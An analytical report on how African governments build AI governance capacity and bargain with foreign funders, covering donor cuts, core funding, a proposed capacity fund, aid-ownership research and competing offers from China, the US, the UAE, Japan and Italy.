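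AI4D appears to have withstood the loss of American support. The United States was a partner in the collaboration announced at Bletchley Park in 2023, but the programme continued after USAID closed, and Britain increased its contribution. Having several funders helped. But AI4D may never have relied much on American money, in which case its survival is weak evidence that it could withstand losing a major funder. Several funders can also cut back at once, as Britain's large reductions in its bilateral aid to Africa suggest.

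USAID had paid for the Demographic and Health Surveys since the 1980s, and many poorer countries rely on them for basic figures on births, child deaths and nutrition. National statistics offices usually did the interviewing, while an American contractor provided the common questionnaire, technical help and data processing. When the money stopped in early 2025, the contractor paused the programme. The local interviewers still knew how to run a survey, but they had lost the organisation that made their results comparable across countries. The Gates Foundation later paid for part of the work to resume.

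If Canada and Britain stopped funding the Global Index on Responsible AI, its national researchers would keep their skills and could still advise their own governments. The comparison between countries would probably end unless someone else paid for the coordination. Funders who want expertise to last after their funding ends could therefore train several regional hubs to run the whole index, not just collect data for it.

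No study appears to have followed up AI policy staff whose posts depended on USAID. One would be worth doing soon, while former colleagues still know where everyone went. Researchers would need to find out whether people stayed in AI policy and whether they kept working on the same problems under a new funder, because an institute might keep its staff by switching from labour rights to crop diseases.

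### Project, core and pooled funding

Funders make several separate choices about how to support an institute. They can restrict the money to a project or give *core funding*, which the institute can spend as it sees fit. They can commit for one year or ten. They can give alone or *pool* their money with others under a single set of rules. A pooled grant can still be short and tightly restricted, so pooling by itself does not give an institute more freedom.

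Longer grants leave researchers more time for research. Suppose an institute has ten researchers, each paid from a separate grant, and that one application in four succeeds and each takes two weeks to write. With two-year grants, five end every year, and replacing them takes about 20 applications, or 40 weeks of work. With five-year grants, only two end each year, and replacing them takes about eight applications, or 16 weeks. The longer grants free almost half a year of one researcher's time every year, without raising the funders' annual costs.

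Some recent AI work has longer support. Whitehead (2026), in *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project*, reports on a four-year project by African and European organisations that want African perspectives to count in global AI rules. A doctoral student could finish a thesis in that time, which may do more for local expertise than writing a report each year.

The fullest test of core funding is the Think Tank Initiative, which IDRC managed from 2008 to 2019 and funded jointly with Britain, Norway, and the Hewlett and Gates foundations. Its second phase supported 43 policy institutes in 20 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A mostly qualitative external evaluation by the consultancy NIRAS found that flexible money helped institutes keep senior researchers, improve their work and pursue more of their own questions. Many still had trouble replacing the money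 when the programme ended. Some institutes would probably have improved without the programme, because it had selected promising ones.

These results should transfer to AI policy better than the Ugandan ones, because the grantees were the same kind of organisation. AI specialists may be harder to keep than economists, though, since technology companies also want to hire them. An institute might need to spend more of its core grant on salaries, leaving less for new research.

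Core funding has drawbacks too, because a funder finds it harder to say what its money paid for and a poor director can stay in post for years. Pooling funds saves reporting time, but it can leave a rejected applicant with no other funder to approach, particularly if the pool includes every major funder in a small field. A mixture seems best for AI policy institutes, with enough core money to pay a few senior people for five years or more and smaller project grants from funders outside the pool. An institute funded this way can turn down a commission it dislikes without dismissing anyone.

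### The proposed Africa AI Governance Capacity Fund

In May 2026 Lawyers Hub proposed a five-year, $200 million Africa AI Governance Capacity Fund in *Africa–Europe Cooperation on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report it wrote in partnership with AFD. A French official and a former Kenyan official spoke at the launch in Nairobi (TechTrendsKE, *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa’s Growing Influence in AI Policy*, 2026). According to iAfrica (2026), the fund is one of five proposals, along with a regulatory dialogue between the African Union and the EU and a joint research consortium.

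The proposal addresses a real weakness. Around 45 African countries have data protection laws and 39 have a working authority, but Lawyers Hub argues that governments are writing AI strategies faster than they can build institutions to carry them out. None of the bodies proposed in Zimbabwe's strategy is operating yet. Lawyers Hub also thinks that Kenya's proposed AI commissioner will be credible only if the office is properly funded from the start. The Global Center similarly warns in its *Submission to the UN call for written input* that governments cannot meet ambitious AI goals until public servants have the tools and knowledge they need.

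Two hundred million dollars over five years is $40 million a year, or about $740,000 for each of 54 countries. If an AI specialist costs $50,000 a year in salary and overheads, that would pay for nearly 15 people per country. This would transform a ministry with two technology lawyers if the fund spent the money on officials. If the fund spent it on conferences and consultants, the ministry might still have only two lawyers, and they might have less time for their work.

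Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, reports that Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, wants a $10 billion fund for AI technology, which would be 50 times this sum. If both funds went ahead, companies backed by the larger one could hire the regulators whom the smaller one had trained.

#### Who would control it

It is unclear who would pay into the capacity fund or decide how to spend it, which is the most important gap in the proposal. Lawyers Hub specifies that African principal investigators should lead the proposed research consortium, but iAfrica's account of the fund includes no similar condition. A board with a European majority might prefer to fund regulators who want to apply rules like the EU's, while a board controlled by African governments might avoid funding regulators who could embarrass them.

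The organisations behind the proposal also have interests in it. AFD, itself a development finance institution, reports that Lawyers Hub wants such institutions to help strengthen research, regulators and public bodies. Lawyers Hub trains AI policy fellows, so it could reasonably apply for money from the fund. It has had foreign support before, from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for *5 Years of AI Regulation in Africa* (2024). These interests don't make the fund a bad idea, but they are a reason to settle its conflict-of-interest rules before anyone contributes.

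The Global Fund, a large health donor, offers one model for the board. Half of its voting members come from countries and communities that receive its money, half come from donors, and a decision normally needs two-thirds of each group. Neither side can outvote the other, although donors can still decline to contribute. The fund may also not need a new organisation to run it. African governments and several donors, including the World Bank, created the African Capacity Building Foundation in Harare in 1991 to strengthen policymaking, and it later became an agency of the African Union. Lawyers Hub and AFD could look closely at the foundation's record and then ask whether it should host the fund.

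The rules on pay would matter as much as the board. To avoid the Ugandan problem, the fund could pay officials through the ministry on a government salary scale, with a modest supplement for scarce skills. It could also refuse to fund grantees who recruit from the ministry they advise. Some officials would still leave for companies, and a large supplement would annoy colleagues who did equally difficult work without one.

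Five years is also a short time to build a regulator. If the fund paid all 15 salaries throughout, the government would then have to find $750,000 a year at once or lose its team. The government could instead take over three posts each year, starting with $150,000 in the first. A finance ministry that would not agree to this in writing at the start would be unlikely to find the full amount when the funding ends.

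## How recipient governments bargain with funders

Recipient governments can bargain with funders throughout an aid project. They can bring in a second funder, carry out only part of an agreed plan, or turn the money down. A finance ministry may also delay taking over donor-funded salaries so that the donor keeps paying them, though it may just be short of money.

### Outside ties as a resource

The French political scientist Jean-François Bayart called this behaviour *extraversion*. African Arguments' *Vernacular Politics in Africa (2)* (2009) quotes his definition: "mobilizing resources derived from their (possibly unequal) relationship with the external environment". Bayart was writing about African ruling groups, which in his view had drawn on outside ties since before colonial rule. Their reliance on foreigners was therefore partly a strategy, not just a sign of weak states.

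His explanation begins with land. Where land was plentiful and farming needed only simple tools, people could leave a ruler who exploited them and settle elsewhere. *Extraversion, Creolization, and Dependency in the Atlantic Slave Trade* explains that rulers therefore could not take much from their subjects, so foreign trade and alliances became a major source of rulers' power. Subordinates who wanted more autonomy could also use outside ties to gain it.

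An AI minister today may be in a similar position if the finance ministry gives her no budget. A foreign-funded strategy brings her money, international attention and an advantage over other ministries that want to run AI policy. The funder may gain influence over her while she uses its support against her colleagues.

Extraversion is hard to disprove, because an analyst looking for strategy can find it both in accepting aid and in refusing it. A strategy also may not benefit the country. African rulers and merchants bargained actively in the Atlantic slave trade, but the trade still drew their societies into destructive dependence.

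### Why Botswana kept control and Zambia did not

Between 2005 and 2007, a project at Oxford relied mostly on interviews with politicians and officials to study how eight African governments negotiated with donors. *The Politics of Aid* (Fraser and Whitfield 2008) summarises the results, and Lindsay Whitfield edited the full studies as a book.

Fraser and Whitfield use "ownership" only to mean control, and point out that donors often use it to mean a government's commitment to a set of reforms, whoever chose them. To judge how much control a government has, they suggest dividing the policies it carries out into those it chose without considering donors, those that were compromises, and those it accepted reluctantly to get the money. A government that enthusiastically carries out a plan written by a donor's consultants could have very little control, even though donors would credit it with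 plenty of ownership.

Botswana had the most control of the eight. Aid was about 20% of its national income in the first years after independence in 1966, but the government wrote its national plan first and asked donors to choose projects from it. It refused projects whose running costs it could not afford once the donor left. It also insisted that donors' staff work inside ministries instead of in separate project offices, and kept colonial administrators until local officials had the experience to replace them. Diamonds made the country rich enough to do without aid by the early 1980s.

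Zambia was one of the five countries with the least control. A debt crisis in the early 1980s left it dependent on the World Bank and the IMF just as both were seeking greater changes to their borrowers' policies. The two lenders pushed Zambia to dismantle its planning departments. Its finance ministry later assigned a team to each major donor, which gave each team an incentive to stay on good terms with its donor so that the aid would continue. In 1989 donors had frozen aid after Zambia tried to revisit loan conditions it had already accepted. Negotiators still cited the freeze as a lesson when the researchers interviewed them.

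Rwanda and Ethiopia controlled their policies much better than Zambia and Ghana, although they depended more on aid. In 2005 aid was equal to 27.1% of national income in Rwanda and 17.4% in Ethiopia, compared with 13.9% in Zambia and 10.6% in Ghana. Fraser and Whitfield attribute the difference in control to *negotiating capital*, the leverage a government gets from its economic, political, ideological and institutional circumstances. Rwanda's leaders could remind donors that some of them had supported the government behind the 1994 genocide and others had failed to stop it. Ethiopia had a long-established civil service and was an important ally of the United States. Both governments were confident that donors would stay, and were willing to risk losing them.

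The ranking depends on the researchers' judgement, and Fraser and Whitfield warn against assuming that one country's tactics will work in another. Few governments can expect diamond wealth like Botswana's, but its rule about running costs would be easy to apply to AI. For example, a ministry could refuse a donated computing centre if it could not pay the electricity bill.

The weaker governments also spent most of their time responding to donors' demands. Mozambique had 29 working groups on sectors and themes, all of which included donors.

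### Rwanda's and Ghana's AI policies

According to Techpoint Africa, Thompson Kwarkye's study *"We know what we are doing"* compares Rwanda's and Ghana's AI policies, including how each country developed them, which principles they share, and how their governance and implementation differ. In his summary for UCD, Kwarkye concludes that developing the policies was deeply political in both countries.

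Kwarkye calls Rwanda's attitude to foreign technology powers "defensive" and Ghana's "accommodative". Rwanda's government links control of data to national security, which he traces to the country's history of identity-based violence, and works with partners that let it follow its own policy. Ghana's government presents AI as a way to attract foreign investment and welcomes partnerships as a source of innovation. Both countries adopted widely accepted principles such as privacy and reducing bias, and both had help from GIZ and The Future Society. Rwanda therefore accepts foreign help but is defensive about its terms.

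The contrast fits Fraser and Whitfield's earlier finding that Rwanda had more control over donors than Ghana did, but more recent deals complicate the comparison. iAfrica reports that Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia rejected US-linked agreements that would have moved their citizens' health data abroad. But Rwanda partnered with the American AI company Anthropic to train people and improve public services. A researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance criticised the deal for letting Anthropic pass on the cost of getting people to adopt its technology.

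Rwanda, the "defensive" government, signed with Americans, while the "accommodative" one turned them down. Rwanda may have decided that Anthropic suited its plans, in which case Kwarkye's description still holds. Even so, a label based on how a government wrote its policy does not reliably predict which contracts it will sign.

### How officials say they negotiate

Folashadé Soulé, an Oxford researcher, led interviews with 18 ministers, officials, executives and experts about Africa's digital partnerships. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, supported the project and published the interviews. CIGI's *Negotiating Africa's Digital Partnerships amid Geopolitical Competition* (2024) is mostly about cables, identity systems and cybersecurity, so its lessons apply to AI policy by analogy.

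Togo's digital minister, Cina Lawson, said her government sets its priorities first and then looks for partners who can deliver them. After writing a cybersecurity strategy in 2018, Togo set up a joint venture with Asseco, a Polish software company. Lawson wanted more than equipment and a training course, so Asseco became a minority shareholder, which gave it a stake in the venture's success, and has to train an entirely Togolese technical team during its ten-year mandate.

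Togo was equally demanding about its biometric identity system. Lawson wanted the supplier to write job descriptions for Togolese staff, help select them and let them shadow its own team throughout. The trainees would then have to pass tests for an internationally recognised certificate. Togo also uses open-source software where it can, to avoid depending on a single vendor. A ministry could similarly require a consultant drafting its AI strategy to work alongside named officials and leave some chapters for them to write.

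Benin prefers to work with a mix of partners. Marc-André Loko, who runs its digital agency, described working with Estonia and Rwanda on online government services and with Chinese companies on infrastructure, because the Chinese companies bring loans and let Benin postpone payments. French companies have often done the feasibility studies, and Western auditors check large projects. Loko found Chinese companies more flexible than many Western ones, which tend to bring a fixed framework, but added that Benin needs a strong negotiating team to benefit.

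Benin also had some foreign help in setting its own priorities. The government worked with the consultancy Monitor Deloitte on the digital part of its 2016 plan and with Jones Day, an international law firm, on its digital code. A government that chooses partners to fit a national plan has more control than one that accepts whatever it is offered, but less than it seems to have if consultants wrote much of the plan.

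Lionel Chobli, who runs a telecoms company in Guinea, gave a less flattering account than ministers and agency heads, who describe themselves as shrewd negotiators. China's export-import bank lent Guinea $238 million for a 4,300-kilometre fibre-optic network, but the state company in charge had difficulty operating and maintaining it. When Chinese equipment developed a fault that local technicians could not fix, Guinea replaced it with Western equipment the technicians knew better. Guinea's experience suggests that Togo was wise to insist on training.

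### How rival funders change the terms

A government can ask a funder for more when it has another possible source of money. If China offers a loan with no policy conditions, the World Bank has to make its own loan more attractive or risk losing the borrower. The Chinese offer can help even if the government never accepts it, as long as the Bank believes the government might.

*Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez, 2017) used data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. A loan that would otherwise have had 40 conditions would have 34 after a one-point increase.

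Maroof's *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* explains that Hernandez thought the Bank might demand more reforms if Chinese money seemed to leave a country with too much debt. The number of conditions fell instead, which suggests that competition mattered more. But China may also have favoured governments that the Bank would have treated leniently anyway, and Clarke and Dolan (2020) found that Chinese bilateral aid did not affect how strict the Bank's conditions were. The number of conditions can also fall because the Bank has dropped the trivial ones.

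Rich donors differ in how much they affect the Bank's conditions. Hernandez found that the Bank set fewer conditions for better-off borrowers that also received money from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, but this effect disappeared after the turn of the millennium. A rival's money probably changes the Bank's terms only if borrowers could realistically use it in place of the Bank's.

Governments have difficulty getting better terms on AI governance because foreign powers compete hardest over infrastructure, while many of the Western funders that pay for policy advice coordinate with one another. A Chinese data centre can replace an American one, but not a German-funded lawyer who can draft an AI bill. A ministry may therefore have several bidders for its computing contract but only one real offer of help with its law.

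### What five countries offer, and what they want

In *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*, Chen and Sukhatme describe China's approach as state-led and America's as company-led. The UAE, Japan and Italy have also made large offers. The right-hand column below includes funders' likely gains as well as their stated terms, because funders do not always say what they expect in return.

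| Country | What it offers | What it wants or is likely to gain |
|---|---|---|
| China | Loans, networks, data centres, training and research partnerships | Repayment, business for Chinese companies and sometimes exclusivity |
| UAE | $1 billion for AI infrastructure and services across Africa, and a $1 billion hub in Ghana | Probably a return on its investment and political influence |
| Japan | Training for 30,000 AI experts | Skilled staff for Japanese companies and a wider market for their technology |
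| Italy | Computing power and mentoring for start-ups | Business partnerships and a new kind of relationship with Africa |
| United States | Mostly company projects, including research, cloud services and support for start-ups | Customers, purchase commitments and, in some proposed deals, access to data |

In 2024, China announced plans for 20 digital infrastructure projects with African countries between 2025 and 2027. Data centres also need electricity, and Okolo cites estimates that Chinese companies are funding ten times as much new power capacity in Africa as American ones, in 15 countries compared with three. In Guinea, according to Chobli, the Chinese side cared most about being assured of exclusivity.

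The UAE announced its plan for Africa in November 2025. Okolo thinks the plan could give African countries another source of computing power, but warns that the UAE has supported autocratic leaders and armed groups in the region. The UAE's offer may appeal most to governments that other donors would question about human rights.

Japan plans to work with 20 to 30 leading African universities to teach students to handle large datasets and apply AI to business. TechCabal suggests this could spread Japanese AI standards among African companies. Italy presents its programme as a move from traditional aid to partnership, and its enterprise minister promised computing power for 500,000 African start-ups over three years. An early accelerator programme at the Italian-supported AI hub had places for 120 start-ups.

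America's offers come mainly from companies, so the terms are often commercial. Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya. According to iAfrica, the project stalled because the government did not commit to buying as much computing capacity as the companies demanded. Kenya may have avoided paying for capacity it did not need, but it also did not get the data centre. The case also shows that two of the rivals in the table can make a joint offer, which leaves a government with one offer instead of two.

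The five countries' terms mostly concern what African governments and companies will buy, and from whom. None of the countries appears to require a particular AI law in return.

### Whether choice brings freedom

A government has most choice before it signs. Once a ministry has put its records on a supplier's system and trained its staff to use it, leaving becomes expensive. The most the supplier can charge when the contract ends is then roughly:

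*a rival's price + the cost of switching*

Suppose several companies compete for a ministry's AI contract and push the price down to $10 million. Five years later, switching suppliers would cost the ministry another $6 million to move the records and retrain the staff. The current supplier can now ask for almost $16 million, even if its rivals would still do the work for $10 million. It can therefore recover much of the discount it gave to win the first contract.

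Competition therefore gives a government lasting freedom only if the government uses its early advantage to make it easier to leave a supplier, not just to get a lower price. Togo's preference for open-source software and trained local staff makes leaving easier, and a clause requiring the supplier to hand over all records in a usable format would also help.

Even a government that uses several suppliers can lose one funder by accepting another's technology. A Western embassy, for example, told one Guinean internet provider that it would not accept the provider's service if the provider used any Chinese equipment. A government that wants to keep both funders may have to build parts of its system twice.

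#### Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt

Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt are a hard test of whether having a choice of funders gives governments more freedom. Since January 2025, all three have published AI strategies that treat dependence on American technology companies as a threat to their security and sovereignty, according to iAfrica. But Google promised money to carry out Nigeria's strategy, European and Canadian donors helped Kenya write its strategy, and the World Bank has offered to support Egypt's.

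The contradiction is sharpest in Nigeria, which says it depends too heavily on Google, among other companies. German or Canadian help with Kenya's strategy does not make Kenya more reliant on Microsoft's servers, though it may influence what the government worries about. If the World Bank's support for Egypt pays for American cloud services, Egypt could be borrowing money to deepen the dependence it wants to reduce.

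A government can also complain about dependence to get a better deal. By publicly describing American companies as a risk, Nigeria signals that it may look elsewhere and invites offers from their competitors. This is probably the kind of tactic Bayart described. The complaint would then be both sincere and useful, and taking Google's money would not make it false.

There is some evidence that the governments mean what they write in their strategies. Nigeria refused the health-data agreement, and Kenya would not promise to buy computing from Microsoft and G42. These refusals are better evidence than a paragraph in a strategy because a government gives something up when it refuses a deal.

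Still, alternatives that do not depend on some outside party are hard to find. Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data centre capacity. Cassava, an African company, opened an "AI factory" in South Africa with the American chipmaker Nvidia, and a Kenyan data centre company is working with Oracle on the country's first public cloud region. The planned $60 billion Africa AI Fund would buy 12,000 Nvidia processors. Several open-source African AI projects receive grants from Meta and run on Google's cloud.

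Many governments are trying to control the parts of AI that matter most to them. Some favour storing data at home while foreign companies process it abroad. But some North African countries built their own data centres and then hired outside companies to manage them, and they risk becoming dependent on those companies. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance argues that complete independence is unrealistic, but that African countries can have stronger control over sensitive data, better procurement rules and clearer accountability for foreign suppliers. By that standard, having a choice of funders gives a government more freedom, but only if it has the staff to write and enforce a good contract.

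#### Bargaining together

Funders can also choose between governments, and a company that dislikes Kenya's terms can try Ghana unless the two governments agree on common terms. Lawson told Soulé that small countries like Togo can influence global rules only by acting together. She complained that larger countries tend to focus on their own issues when they take charge, and suggested that Nigeria, for example, could speak for West Africa.

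Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, told reporters that countries underestimate the cost of coordination and always have an incentive to negotiate alone. A large country could probably get a better deal alone than its neighbours could, so it has less reason to wait for them. Smart Africa, an alliance that had 36 member states when CIGI published its report, can pool expertise, but Google and Huawei are among its major funders. According to CIGI, their contributions give them privileged access to policymakers and heads of state. The companies can therefore help fund the body through which governments hope to bargain with them.

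### When rulers bargain for themselves

A government can negotiate skilfully with funders and still leave most of its citizens no better off. Fraser and Whitfield measure how much control a government has, but not how it uses that control. They argue that protecting national decisions from foreign influence is necessary for popular control but does not guarantee it.

The governments of Ethiopia and Rwanda both resisted donors successfully, but their opponents at home may not have seen this as a victory for national freedom. The United States, which provided nearly 30% of Ethiopia's aid, kept giving it after the apparent rigging of the 2005 election and the repression that followed. Rwanda's government suspended democracy and invaded a neighbour without losing its foreign finance.

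Competition between funders can make the problem worse by removing conditions that citizens would have wanted. Nigeria's lenders withheld money for its identity scheme until it had a data protection law. If a rival had offered the same $430 million without that condition, the government could have registered tens of millions of people before an act of parliament protected their data. Hernandez's count of conditions would have been one lower, and a study of bargaining might have treated that as a success.

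*China and the World Bank*, an AidData working paper on stability in Africa, found on average no increase in outright conflict from either funder's aid. But it associated Chinese aid with more government repression and greater acceptance of authoritarian norms, and World Bank projects with stronger democratic values. The study covers aid in general, so it cannot show what a Chinese-built AI system would do. Still, a government that wants to watch its critics can do so more easily if it can choose a supplier that does not ask how the system will be used.

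The term "digital sovereignty" can obscure a conflict between a government's interests and those of its citizens. Some of Soulé's interviewees observed that African governments often treat cybersecurity as a matter of national security, and respond to crises by shutting down the internet or blocking services. Storing data within the country protects citizens from foreign companies, but it may also make it easier for their own police to access the data.

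Citizens have more say when people outside the government can examine a deal before it is final. CIGI recommends that governments draw on the expertise of civil society organisations such as the Africa Digital Rights Hub in Ghana, whose specialists can supply knowledge that public agencies lack. Such a group could ask whether an AI contract lets patients see their records, which neither the supplier nor the finance ministry has much reason to raise. In Guinea, by contrast, Chobli says that outsiders had little access to the negotiations over the fibre-optic network, which is funded with a 30-year Chinese loan.
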